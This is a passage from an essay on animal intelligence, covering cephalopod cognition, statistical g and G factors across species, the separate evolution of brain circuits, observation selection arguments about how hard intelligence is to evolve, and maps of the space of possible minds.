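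In the waiting test, cuttlefish showed self-control by holding out for better prey. The animals that waited longest also tended to do best at reversal learning, with a correlation of about 0.77. If the correlation holds up in a larger sample, it would link self-control to learning in general. But cuttlefish hunt alone and depend on camouflage, which they have to break to feed. Pendleton and Clayton suggest that this way of life may have shaped their mental abilities, and an animal living this way would benefit from keeping still until a meal is worth the risk. The test therefore shows impressive self-control, but it doesn't show how widely cuttlefish apply it.

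Their camouflage is flexible within a narrow area. Young cuttlefish display false eyespots to predators that hunt by sight but flee at once from those that hunt by smell. Small males can show courtship colours to a female on one side of the body while imitating a female on the other to deceive a rival. These displays require quick decisions, but only about what to do with the skin, so they are better evidence of a highly developed speciality than of general intelligence.

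### A short life without parents

Octopuses and cuttlefish rarely live more than two years, and some cephalopods live only a few months, according to The New York Times (2018). Parents do not raise their young, adults form no lasting bonds, and many die after breeding once. By comparison, Amodio and colleagues report that corvids typically live more than 15 years, and whales and apes more than 40.

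Cephalopods do not fit two common explanations of how intelligence evolves. One is that living in groups favours intelligence, because animals have to keep track of allies and rivals. The other connects large brains with long lives. A large brain takes a lot of energy to grow and time to fill with useful experience, so it should most benefit an animal that survives for years. Cephalopods do fit a third explanation, that intelligence helps animals find and handle many kinds of food, but this doesn't explain why their lives stayed so short.

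Amodio and colleagues propose that the loss of the shell explains both the flexible behaviour and the short life. About 530 million years ago, the snail-like ancestors of cephalopods began to use their shells for buoyancy. Arms and a centralised brain seem to have appeared around the same time. When some of their descendants later lost the external shell, they could move into many new habitats but were also much easier to eat. Flexible behaviour helped them deal with the varied problems of the new habitats. Because of predators, few would live long however slowly they aged, so evolution favoured those that grew fast and bred early.

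The two parts of this explanation are in tension. An animal that is likely to be eaten soon has less time to benefit from anything it learns, so danger alone could just as well favour a small brain and even earlier breeding. The hypothesis works only if intelligence helped so much with hunting and escaping that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks within months.

The order of events is also uncertain. Perhaps cephalopods first became good at hiding, fleeing and hunting and could then survive without their shells, in which case the loss was a result of their intelligence. This is hard to check because soft bodies leave few fossils. The simpler behaviour of nautiluses, the only living cephalopods with an external shell, fits the hypothesis, but a single comparison can't separate the effect of the shell from the effects of other differences between nautiluses and octopuses.

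### A candidate for broad but weak

Whatever its cause, this way of life limits how much an octopus can know. It has to discover most things for itself in a year or two, and it cannot pass them on to its young. A new way to open a clam is probably lost when the octopus that found it dies, so nothing resembling human culture can build up over generations. Many hard problems are easier for an animal that has already learned to solve simpler ones. An octopus has little time to do this, which should limit how hard a problem it can solve. But it could still learn a little about many kinds of things, so it is a plausible example of a mind that is broad but weak.

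The evidence for the low level is better than that for the breadth. New Savanna's *How intelligent is a cephalopod?* (2020) reprints the summary of a review by Alexandra Schnell and colleagues, who warn that simple mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour. As with ravens, this warning affects the estimate of an octopus's level but not the estimate of its breadth.

A more serious objection to the claim of breadth is that an octopus might solve jars, drawers and L-shaped containers in the same way, by exploring them with its arms until food comes out. They would then count as one kind of task rather than several. Most of the other tests also depend on hunting, since the octopus shows what it has learned by attacking a ball or leaving it alone. There is little evidence outside these areas, and the Brooks Institute's *Cephalopod Cognition and Sentience* (2025) notes that no cephalopod has passed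 the mirror test.

No one has yet given a broad test battery to enough octopuses to estimate their generality. Borrelli and colleagues came closest, with a series of eight tests over 12 days that included the black box and the clear one. They also measured how the octopuses adjusted to captivity, how they reacted to new objects and how quickly they learned to avoid a ball that gave them a shock. All 55 octopuses learned to avoid it, typically within nine trials.

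Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues (2023), in *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance*, reanalysed the results of 54 of these octopuses. Their 28 measures, which left out the clear box, fell into four groups: learning from others, learning alone, adjusting to captivity and interest in new objects. Together the groups explained 58% of the variation, and no single factor was common to all of them. Individual octopuses may still have broad abilities, because a g factor describes how performance on different tasks correlates across individuals, not the range of tasks one individual can do. Many of the measures also recorded how long an octopus took to approach or attack something, which depends on boldness as well as ability. For example, octopuses that were more interested in new objects were more likely to solve the clear box.

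Estimating generality properly would require several unrelated kinds of task, each ranging from trivial to very hard. Borrelli and colleagues tested many octopuses, but tested each skill at only one or two levels of difficulty. Richter and colleagues used a series of levels, but only seven octopuses and one type of puzzle, which took the animals an average of 20 days to complete. Ten puzzles of that length would take 200 days, more than a quarter of even a two-year life, so the animals would be much older in the last tests than in the first.

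## Whether breadth and level rise together across species

The evidence on ravens, dolphins and octopuses comes from separate lines of research, so it can't show whether species that solve harder problems also solve more kinds of problem. Testing this requires giving many species the same set of tasks, and the results could follow one of three patterns.

Species that are good at remembering hidden food might also tend to be good at judging quantities and using tools. Scores on unrelated tasks would then correlate across species, giving a strong G factor, which is like g but computed from species instead of individuals. Alternatively, each species might have its own strengths. The correlations would then be close to zero, and an animal's way of life would be the best guide to its abilities. The psychologist Euan Macphail proposed a third possibility in the 1980s, that non-human vertebrates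 do not differ in intelligence at all. If so, differences in their scores should shrink as experimenters make tests fairer to each species' senses, movements and motivation.

### Correlations between individuals

Researchers have more data comparing individuals within a species than comparing different species. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that g typically explains about 40% of the variation in test scores among people and 30 to 40% among rodents.

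The table below gives some examples. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) summarises the mouse experiments. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) reports the results for tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, and *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (Soravia, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports those for pied babblers, wild birds of the Kalahari. The last column gives the approximate average correlation between tasks that would produce each result.

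| Animals | Individuals | Tasks | Variation explained by g | Average correlation implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 21 to 241 per experiment | 5 | 38–43% | 0.23–0.29 |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | 0.38 |
| Cotton-top tamarins | 22 | 11 | About 13% | 0.12 |
| Southern pied babblers | 38 | 3 | 59.5% | 0.39 |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | 0.21 |

The share of variation that the main component explains depends heavily on the number of tasks. If *k* tasks all correlate with one another at *r*, that share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Three unrelated tasks would give 33%, and six would give 17%. The babblers' figure is higher than the macaques', but the implied correlations are almost the same. The tamarin percentage comes from a different method that counts only the variation that tasks share, so the tamarins' correlation is a better basis for comparison.

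The macaques ranged in age from young adults to animals of 29 and over, and their general factor declined with age. Some of the correlation therefore comes from old monkeys doing worse on all the tasks. In other studies, the correlations between tasks are often weak. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* reports that 26 of the 45 correlations in three earlier studies were below 0.25.

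Whether g appears can depend on the choice of tasks. Flaim and Blaisdell gave 22 pigeons tests of associative learning, memory, flexibility and reaction time. When the analysis included the reaction-time test, the scores formed two components, and neither was positively related to every task. Without that test, the first component was positively related to every task. The researchers had a reason to leave it out, because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move.

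*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (Van Horik, Langley and colleagues, 2018) shows the problem more systematically. The researchers raised pheasants under identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks. The full set produced no significant general factor (g). They then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and in 14 of them found a general factor that explained 28 to 35% of the variation. A study that had used only one of those 14 sets could have reported g in pheasants.

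Studies that gave chimpanzees much the same test battery disagree about whether they have g. Burkart and colleagues describe one analysis of 106 chimpanzees that found no g, only a spatial factor and a second factor that mixed physical and social tasks. Another team tested 99 chimpanzees and found g. They estimated that 53% of the variation in g was heritable, and their results were stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. The statistical method explains some of the disagreement, because the second team's data also seemed to lack g after rotation, an optional step that makes separate factors stand out.

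### How g can appear without general reasoning

Small samples can produce an apparent g by chance. With 16 animals and six unrelated tasks, the first component explains about a third of the variation on average through chance correlations alone, which is close to the robins' 34%. The robins may still have a real g, but the percentage is little evidence of it. Burkart and colleagues emphasise that small samples can also hide a real g, so a small study that fails to find one is only weak evidence against it.

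Associative learning can produce a g that is real but has little to do with reasoning. In a commentary published with Burkart and colleagues' review, Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea point out that most animal tests measure how quickly a subject learns what brings food. An animal that quickly links food with a colour may also quickly link it with a place, and so do well on tests of both just because it forms associations quickly.

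The babbler study is open to this objection, as Soravia and colleagues acknowledge. The birds learned which of two shades marked a hidden mealworm and, a day later, learned the reverse. In a separate test, they had to walk around a transparent barrier to reach a mealworm. Each score was the number of trials a bird needed to get six right in a row, so a fast learner would tend to do well on all three tests. Van Horik and Lea recommend adding tests in which every animal first trains to the same standard and then faces a single new problem. If g also predicted success on those, it would reflect more than learning speed.

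Experiments on mice come closest to this. Mice with higher g scores were better at finding an efficient way to search a complex maze and at working out what a new item meant by ruling out familiar ones. Their g scores were also related to attention and working memory. In another experiment, researchers took 21 measures of traits such as balance, running speed and reactions to stress, and found that fear, general activity and physical ability did not explain g. This is fairly good evidence that g in mice involves more than temperament or physical fitness, though it doesn't show that a single reasoning ability is responsible.

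Franck Ramus argues in another commentary that g can arise without such an ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores will correlate if each test draws on several abilities and each ability contributes to several tests. Ramus extends this to biology, arguing that even a mind made entirely of specialised parts should show g, because a gene or a poor diet can affect many parts of the brain at once. Similarly, cars left outdoors tend to have worse brakes, lights and locks than cars kept in a garage, although no single part does all three jobs. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch use the same idea to predict that most animal species should show g, whether or not they have general intelligence, because harmful mutations tend to damage several abilities together.

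### Rankings of primates

The evidence for a common ranking is stronger when researchers compare species than when they compare individuals. Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined results from 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory problem, including detours, tool use and reversal learning. According to Banerjee and colleagues, a single ranking correctly predicted which of two groups would do better in 85% of comparisons, while the same method was correct in only 64.5% of comparisons between individual tamarins. They suggest this is because primate groups differ from one another much more than tamarins do. Averaging probably also explains part of the gap, because one animal's bad day has less effect on a group's average.

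Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. Burkart and colleagues report that one factor explained 65% of the variation, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56, roughly twice the figure for mice. Species that scored high on this factor also tended to have large brains and to rank high in Deaner's analysis. The agreement between the two analyses is the best evidence for a common ranking, because they used different kinds of data with different weaknesses.

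Primates that place higher in Deaner's ranking also tend to score higher on tests of self-control, including the transparent cylinder. Across 11 kinds of primate, the ranking accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in scores.

However, counts of published behaviour have serious problems. David Shuker and colleagues note in their commentary that a scientist who watches a large group sees more animals per hour, so every kind of behaviour is recorded more often in species that live in large groups. Ludwig Huber adds that reports of imitation in marmosets and their relatives are very rare, although laboratory experiments have proved that marmosets imitate. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchins account for 96% of recorded cases of tool use in primates, so any correlation with tool use depends heavily on these few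 animals.

These objections don't apply to Deaner's analysis, which used experiments, but Shuker and colleagues raise another that does. Primates differ in how well they judge depth and handle objects, and both skills affect performance on many laboratory tasks. A species that is good at both could rank high on problems that have little else in common.

Amici and colleagues (2012), however, compared seven primate species directly, using 17 tasks taken by 99 animals, and found no G. Burkart and colleagues reply that the species were too similar and that scores from individual animals are very noisy. Their reply is reasonable, and seven species are also very few for estimating a correlation.

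Ramus thinks that G, like g, arises from shared parts. As species diverge, the genes that change affect more than one ability, so species come to differ in several abilities together. This is a good argument against treating G as a single mental faculty. It has little bearing on whether abilities rise together, because if a larger brain improved every specialised skill, species would still rank in a similar order on each one.

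Almost all of this evidence comes from primates. Bird species that innovate more also tend to use tools more and learn faster, but Irene Pepperberg points out that crows and parrots lack formal analyses like those for primates and rodents. Burkart and colleagues' tables of studies include no cetaceans or cephalopods. The octopus study that found no single factor compared individuals of one species, so it can't show how octopuses rank against other animals. Primates have similar hands, eyes and brains, which makes it easier for one ranking to fit them all, but we have much less reason to expect the same ranking to fit an octopus.

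### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail argued that non-human vertebrates all use the same general mechanisms equally well, and that these mechanisms amount to associative learning. He attributed differences in test scores to what he called contextual variables, such as how well an animal sees the apparatus, whether it can make the required movement and how much it wants the reward. His position was a null hypothesis, so anyone claiming that one species was more intelligent than another had to prove it.

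Many results show that an animal's performance depends heavily on context. In the trap-tube problem, an ape uses a tool to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* reports that apes learned much faster once they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away. Motivation can create false differences in ability even within a species. Male marmosets seemed worse than females at some problems, but the difference disappeared when researchers accounted for whether the animals were paying attention.

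No single task can rule out every contextual explanation for an animal's performance. Burkart and colleagues consider reversal learning less vulnerable to such explanations, because an animal must first learn the original choice, which shows that it can see the options and wants the food. But *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* lists a study in which more anxious long-tailed macaques did worse at reversal learning.

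Studies of birds provide a stronger reply to Macphail. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* argues that context should be harder to control for when comparing distant relatives, so if context explained all the differences between species, distantly related species should differ the most. Object permanence tests contradict that prediction. Apes, crows and parrots can all find food after it moves out of sight inside a container, but four species of lemur cannot, although lemurs are much more closely related to apes than birds are. Ring doves also fail.

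The failures are more convincing because the lemurs can follow food that moves in plain view from one hiding place to another, and the doves can find food that stays where they saw it hidden. Poor eyesight or lack of appetite should have made them fail those easier tests too. Macphail could still reply that the harder version requires longer attention, which might vary with motivation. He would then need to explain why crows, parrots and apes are all more attentive than their closer relatives, and it would be simpler to accept that the species differ in ability.

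Other bird studies also count against Macphail, but they support separate strengths more than a common ranking. Corvids that hoard food do about as well as those that don't on a task based on colour, but better on one based on location. Clark's nutcrackers, which can remember thousands of stores, did worse than pinyon jays at reversal learning, even when the task involved locations. Pinyon jays, which live in flocks of up to 500 birds, also did better than scrub-jays at working out that if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. The pinyon jays' advantage covers several tasks, so separate strengths and a common ranking may both occur within the same family.

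Macphail's claim that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence is therefore probably wrong, but many published differences may still be due to context. If he were right, breadth and level could not rise together across these species, because neither would vary. A goldfish and a chimpanzee would have the same general learning ability, and the intelligence of every vertebrate except humans might be broad but weak.

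### What a strong G factor leaves open

An animal can be broad but weak even when a common ranking suggests that each species is either good at most things or bad at most things. An invented example shows how. Each task's number is the hardest level a species can solve on a shared scale from 0 to 10. As with the handyman and the builder, capability is the average of these limits, and spread is their standard deviation.

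| Species | Memory | Hidden objects | Quantities | Social cues | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 | 0.4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.25 | 0.4 |

Every pair of tasks correlates above 0.9, and a single component explains about 97% of the variation, so G is nearly as strong as it can be. Yet species A is broad but weak, solving easy problems of all four kinds but no hard ones. Breadth is almost the same in all four species, although D's capability is more than three times A's. When every species is this even across tasks, a strong G requires a species like A, because the lowest-ranked species must be weak at everything.

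We also can't tell from G whether each species is even across tasks. Suppose every species' limit were two levels higher on memory and two levels lower on quantities. The correlations would stay the same, because they don't depend on the average score on each task. But A's limits would be 4, 3, 0 and 3, so its capability would still be 2.5 while its spread would triple to 1.5. The same strong G could therefore come from generalists or from species that all share the same speciality.

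To find out whether breadth rises with level, researchers would have to measure both in each species. That requires a common difficulty scale and tasks easy enough for the weakest species to pass. Lemurs and their relatives come last in the primate rankings, but a lemur that fails nine laboratory problems might solve easier versions of all nine or of only two. Lemurs that can track food in plain view but lose track of it when it is moved inside a container have passed the easier version of one problem. They would need to pass easier versions of problems in many other areas to count as broad but weak.

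## What separate evolution can show about possible minds

Ravens, dolphins and octopuses can all solve more than one kind of problem. They are better evidence about minds in general if each evolved this ability separately, because species that inherited it from a common ancestor count as a single case.

### How separate the brains are

Neuron counts are one way to compare brains. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues published counts for 28 bird species. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion, and a rhesus monkey, whose brain is several times heavier, has about 1.7 billion. Estimates are roughly 6 to 9 billion for great apes, 16 billion for humans and as many as 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale. An octopus has no pallium, and its whole nervous system,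 including its arms, contains between 500 and 600 million neurons.

We can't rank minds by these neuron counts, since nobody has shown that pilot whales can solve harder problems than people. Barton and Barrett compare using such counts to judging engines by their number of cylinders. The number of cylinders may predict how fast a car accelerates, but it explains little about how engines work, and even less if the comparison includes aircraft. The neuron counts do suggest that the lines leading to ravens and monkeys gained most of their neurons separately, because the last common ancestor of birds and mammals almost certainly had far fewer than either animal.

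They could still have added them to circuits they had both inherited. In mammals, birds and reptiles, sensory information passes through three groups of excitatory neurons in the pallium. One group receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, another combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* recounts how Harvey Karten noticed this similarity in the 1960s and proposed that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* similarly argues that this ancestor already had several of the neuron types that now form the layers of the mammalian cortex.

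Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 bear on this dispute. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) reasoned that an inherited circuit should develop in the same order and from the same part of the embryo in every species. To identify neurons that formed at a particular time, they injected chick, mouse and gecko embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA.

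In the mouse cortex, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus are not the first to form, and most of the neurons that combine signals form last. In the chick's main sensory region, the receiving neurons form first, and the last neurons to form are not part of the circuit. Neurons in a second sensory region of the chick form in a third order. The gecko has one circuit that develops like the mouse's and one like the chick's. The mouse and chick circuits also come from different parts of the embryo, and the part that produces the chick's main circuit produces mostly the amygdala and the smell-processing cortex in mammals.

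The same method had already shown that the cerebellum develops in the same order across these groups, so the method can detect inheritance where it exists. Gene activity also differed between the species. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, were similar in chick and mouse, but most excitatory neurons were not. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, except that excitatory neurons in and around the hippocampus had changed little.

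Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) emphasize similarity more in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*. They used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control gene activity in each cell type. Excitatory neurons in birds and mammals resembled each other to varying degrees, with the closest match between a bird region called the mesopallium and the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found a similar match, but they consider those bird neurons to be outside the main three-part circuit.

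The studies are good evidence that the sensory circuits of birds and mammals arose separately, but Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that they can't definitively rule out inheritance from a common ancestor. Evolution might have kept a useful circuit while changing the order in which embryos build it. They counter that no other circuit that biologists consider inherited varies this much in how it develops, and that nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians. The experiments used chickens, and a circuit that crows share with chickens can't by itself explain what crows do better, so the crow's particular abilities must have a later origin.

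### The number of independent cases

The number of separate origins depends on the feature, as it did with the wings of birds and bats. The table counts these origins for crows, parrots, whales, apes and octopuses.

| Feature | Separate origins |
|---|---|
| Nerve cells | One |
| Complex centralised brain | Two (vertebrates and cephalopods) |
| Sensory circuits in the pallium | Probably two (birds and mammals) |
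| Large brain and flexible problem solving | Between two and five |

Whales and apes both inherited a mammalian cortex, and crows and parrots both inherited a bird's brain, so each pair started with much of the same brain structure, whatever they evolved later. A cautious count of separately evolved intelligences would therefore be three (mammals, birds and cephalopods), or only two if the vertebrate brain that mammals and birds share explains most of their intelligence. Insects and their relatives would add another case, because Barton and Barrett list arthropods as a third lineage that separately evolved a complex brain.

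Different claims also need evidence from different animals. Ravens alone are enough to refute the idea that a mind needs a mammal's layered cortex to handle many kinds of problem. We have only octopuses and cuttlefish to refute the idea that it needs a vertebrate's brain, and the evidence that they can handle many kinds of problem is much weaker.

### Why human intelligence is poor evidence about evolution

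The fact that humans evolved doesn't show how likely evolution is to produce human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine this problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* because some philosophers and engineers had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. They compare a universe where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where it evolved, so we would observe the same thing either way. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them.

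Carl Shulman points out in the slides for *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding sonar here is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom make this precise with the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers in some group. Suppose sonar exists either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, and both seem equally likely at first. Finding sonar on our planet makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Finding human intelligence here isn't evidence of how common such intelligence is, because every planet with observers has something like it.

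By this reasoning, crows and octopuses are better evidence than we are. Their abilities evolved outside our ancestry, and we could have existed without them. But they share a distant ancestor with us, which limits what they can prove. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that four other lineages all become flexible problem solvers, and compare three explanations:

- Problem solving is easy to evolve, and each lineage has a 50% chance. The chance that all four succeed is 1 in 16.
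- Each lineage needs its own stroke of luck, with odds of one in a million. The chance that all four succeed is 1 in 10^24.
- Only one planet in a million evolves a nervous system that can be extended this far, but each lineage that inherits it has a 50% chance. We must have inherited it to be here at all, so the chance that the other four succeed is again 1 in 16.

Separately evolved animal intelligences practically rule out the idea that each lineage needed its own luck. But they can't show whether problem solving is easy to evolve or our shared ancestor was extraordinarily lucky, because we would see the same animals either way.

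Some philosophers would add the Self-Indication Assumption, the principle that we should favour theories on which more observers exist. If human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are vastly more observers like us than if it almost never evolves. With equal starting odds, the assumption makes the first case 10^1000 times as likely as the second, even without evidence from animals. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepted it would still believe that intelligence is easy to evolve even if other evidence were a trillion trillion to one against. It also implies that if there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that they exist. Anyone who rejects the assumption because these conclusions seem too extreme has to rely on the evidence from animals.

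### What the shared ancestor might hide

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, but it could already have had a feature that made later brains possible. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with eyes, which have evolved in many lineages. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, but all three use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which their common ancestor already had. An obscure feature of early nerve cells might likewise have been both essential to intelligence and very unlikely to evolve.

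The lineages also evolved on the same planet. If Earth's geology or its position in the solar system is unusually good for intelligent life, crows and octopuses benefited from it as much as we did. The extinction 66 million years ago might be another shared piece of luck, if the animals it removed had been keeping large-brained birds and mammals from evolving.

Shulman and Bostrom also warn that an animal's cleverness may not be a step toward general intelligence. Chess programs beat people at chess, but engineers can't easily adapt the programs' methods to other tasks. A crow's brain might similarly solve the problems of a crow's life by methods that would never extend to algebra. If so, we can learn little from its evolution about how hard human intelligence is to reach.

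Shulman reduces the remaining possibilities to three:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from simple nervous systems.
- Evolution easily reaches the level of a crow or an octopus, but a rare and difficult step separates that level from ours.
- The wormlike ancestor had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and we find it in our ancestry because we could not have evolved without it.

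The first possibility could still be right even though no other species has reached our level, because the first species to do so may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we may now occupy the only place in nature for a dominant toolmaker.

The timing of evolution provides some further evidence. Shulman and Bostrom call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Earth is about four-fifths of the way through that period, with roughly 1.1 billion years left. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps in sequence, then about 0.8^*n* of the planets that complete them in time do so within the first four-fifths of the period. For seven steps this is 21%, which would make our early arrival mildly surprising. For 20 steps it is about 1%, so a long series of hard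 steps is unlikely.

Under the model, one hard step between apes and humans is also possible, but two or more are very unlikely. Suppose that there were seven hard steps and that human intelligence was the last. The other six were equally likely to occur at any time in the preceding 4.4 billion years, so the chance that one of them occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is less than 1%. The model assumes that each hard step has a constant chance of happening once the earlier ones are complete, which may not be true of real evolution.

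Shulman's possibilities have different implications for breadth. If evolution rarely gets past crow-level intelligence, planets with life might often have animals that can solve many kinds of easy problem, but hardly ever one that can solve hard problems. Broad but weak minds would then be the normal result of evolution. If human-level intelligence evolves easily, such minds are more likely to be a stage on the way to stronger ones. If our ancestor's nervous system was a lucky accident, even a crow's abilities may be rare elsewhere. We can't tell from these animals which possibility is true, but they do make it unlikely that crows, dolphins and octopuses each needed a separate, very improbable accident.

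### Whether the animals converged on the same thing

This line of argument assumes that different animals evolved the same kind of ability, which Barton and Barrett doubt. They argue that researchers take traits like planning, reasoning and self-control from human psychology, look for them in other species, and then call what they find convergence. A well-known article asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether apes are wingless crows or bony octopuses. Biologists also rarely describe one animal's metabolism as more advanced than another's, though they often describe minds that way.

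Researchers who test animals only for human abilities introduce a selection effect. They will miss skills that people lack, and may therefore underestimate the range of an animal's abilities. An animal's successes on these tests still count, as when a raven passes a test designed for apes.

Barton and Barrett's second objection is that brains have no boundaries between sensing, thinking and moving. Many researchers treat the senses as input, movement as output and thinking as something in between, so that a fair test only has to correct for differences in eyes and hands. But while the area of cortex that first processes vision is about half as large in macaques as in humans, the later visual areas are only 14% as large, so they account for much more of the difference between the two species. These later areas also contribute to attention, working memory and the handling of numbers, so it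 is hard to say whether they are for seeing or for thinking.

Changes to the body can also change the result of a mental test. In one classic test, an infant repeatedly finds a toy in one place, sees someone hide it in another, and often still reaches for the first. Psychologists have taken this to mean that the infant does not fully understand that hidden objects continue to exist. But infants who fail can pass if an experimenter stands them upright or attaches weights to their arms. Neither change should matter if the test measured only what the infant understands about hidden objects. Similarly, when researchers showed sleight-of-hand tricks to three primate species, the animals' expectations depended partly on how opposable their own thumbs were.

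These experiments show that the body affects how well an animal performs, but not that all mental abilities are tied to one kind of body. They weaken claims about how animals think more than claims about breadth. Generality depends on which tasks an animal solves, so a raven and an ape could be equally general even if they solved every task differently. The objection makes it even harder to find one difficulty scale for different species. And if minds depend on bodies as closely as Barton and Barrett believe, animals are poor evidence about a mind without a body.

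The best reply comes from Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' work on brain circuits. They argue that there may be few efficient ways to do a given job, so circuits with the same function tend to become similar even when they begin differently. They simulated the growth of the chick and mouse circuits by adding neurons to randomly connected networks at the rates seen in real embryos. Both networks developed similar spontaneous activity at similar connection strengths, although their parts grew in different orders. In both species, the real growth order also generally produced a higher score on a mathematical measure of network structure than shuffled orders did.

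They present the general argument as speculation, and a random network is a very simplified brain. The comparison is also between two vertebrates that inherited similar inhibitory neurons. Still, the argument shows how different brains could converge on similar processes. Behaviour provides some support, since crows and monkeys have similar limits on working memory. Finding the same limits in octopuses would be stronger evidence.

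Barton and Barrett accept that behaviour has converged. All animals that move in complicated ways need to link actions into long sequences and adjust them as they go, and complex movement evolved in the same three lineages as complex brains. The disagreement is only about whether similar behaviour comes from similar processes. Either way, separate lineages can each come to solve several kinds of problem.

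### The space of possible minds

In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the "space of possible minds". He wanted to study the many ways minds could differ, instead of looking for one line between things that have minds and things that don't. Each direction in such a space stands for a feature, such as breadth or level, and each point stands for a possible combination of features.

Two dimensions are almost certainly too few to describe a mind. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes minds by features such as how far away their goals can be, how far ahead they look and how many means they have of reaching a goal. These features can vary separately. A honeybee, for example, may navigate over long distances but look only a short way ahead in time.

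Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) draw three such maps in *Cognition spaces*. One covers systems without a nervous system, such as single cells and slime moulds, another animals and artificial agents, and the third people paired with AI systems. On all three, known systems form clusters separated by large empty regions.

The map places animals and artificial agents along three dimensions: the complexity of a system's computation, the complexity of its interactions with others, and its agency. Solé and colleagues define agency by how much a system's own choices affect its survival. A crow has high agency because it will starve if it keeps making bad choices, while a chess program has low agency because it continues to exist however badly it plays. Animals vary widely in agency. Artificial systems cluster where computation is complex but agency is low, with a large gap between them and humans.

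Solé and colleagues place systems on their maps relative to one another instead of measuring them, so the size of a gap has no exact meaning. Choosing different dimensions could also make some gaps disappear or create new ones.

A region may be empty because the combination is physically impossible, because evolution never had a path to it, or because nobody has tried to build it. Solé and colleagues say that the gaps on their map of systems without nerves do not mark impossible kinds of cognition, but when discussing all three maps, they describe the gaps as signs of deep constraints and trade-offs. Both could be true of different gaps, but we can't tell from the maps alone which explanation applies to which gap.

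Their third map includes a region for machines that can hold rich, abstract conversations with people. This region was almost empty until recently, but large language models now occupy it. Anyone who had concluded from the gap that such machines were impossible would have been wrong.

We should expect evolved minds to occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, and we have no reason to treat them as a random sample of it. Pezzulo and Levin note that living things solve problems within limits set by their surroundings, energy, time and memory. Shulman and Bostrom add that the disadvantages of intelligence can outweigh its benefits. Natural selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and it can get stuck with a design that small changes can't improve. Every evolved mind also belongs to an animal whose ancestors all lived long enough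 to breed.

The chess computer Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. An animal with that single ability would starve, so the absence of such animals shows only that evolution doesn't favour such minds. Similarly, if biologists never found an animal that was equally good at every kind of task, or one that solved harder problems than people do, that wouldn't show that such a mind was impossible.

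A single well-measured animal can prove that a combination of traits is possible. If a raven reliably solved easy problems of many unrelated kinds but failed the hard ones, it would show that a mind can be broad but weak. Separate evolution would matter only for the further claim that many kinds of brain can produce this combination. Even with several independent cases, we couldn't know what share of all possible minds are broad but weak, or whether a process other than natural selection would be likely to produce one.

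## The gap between humans and other animals

People prove theorems, write laws and land probes on other planets, and no other animal does anything similar. Yet a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Humans might differ from other animals in the breadth of their abilities, the level of those abilities, or both.

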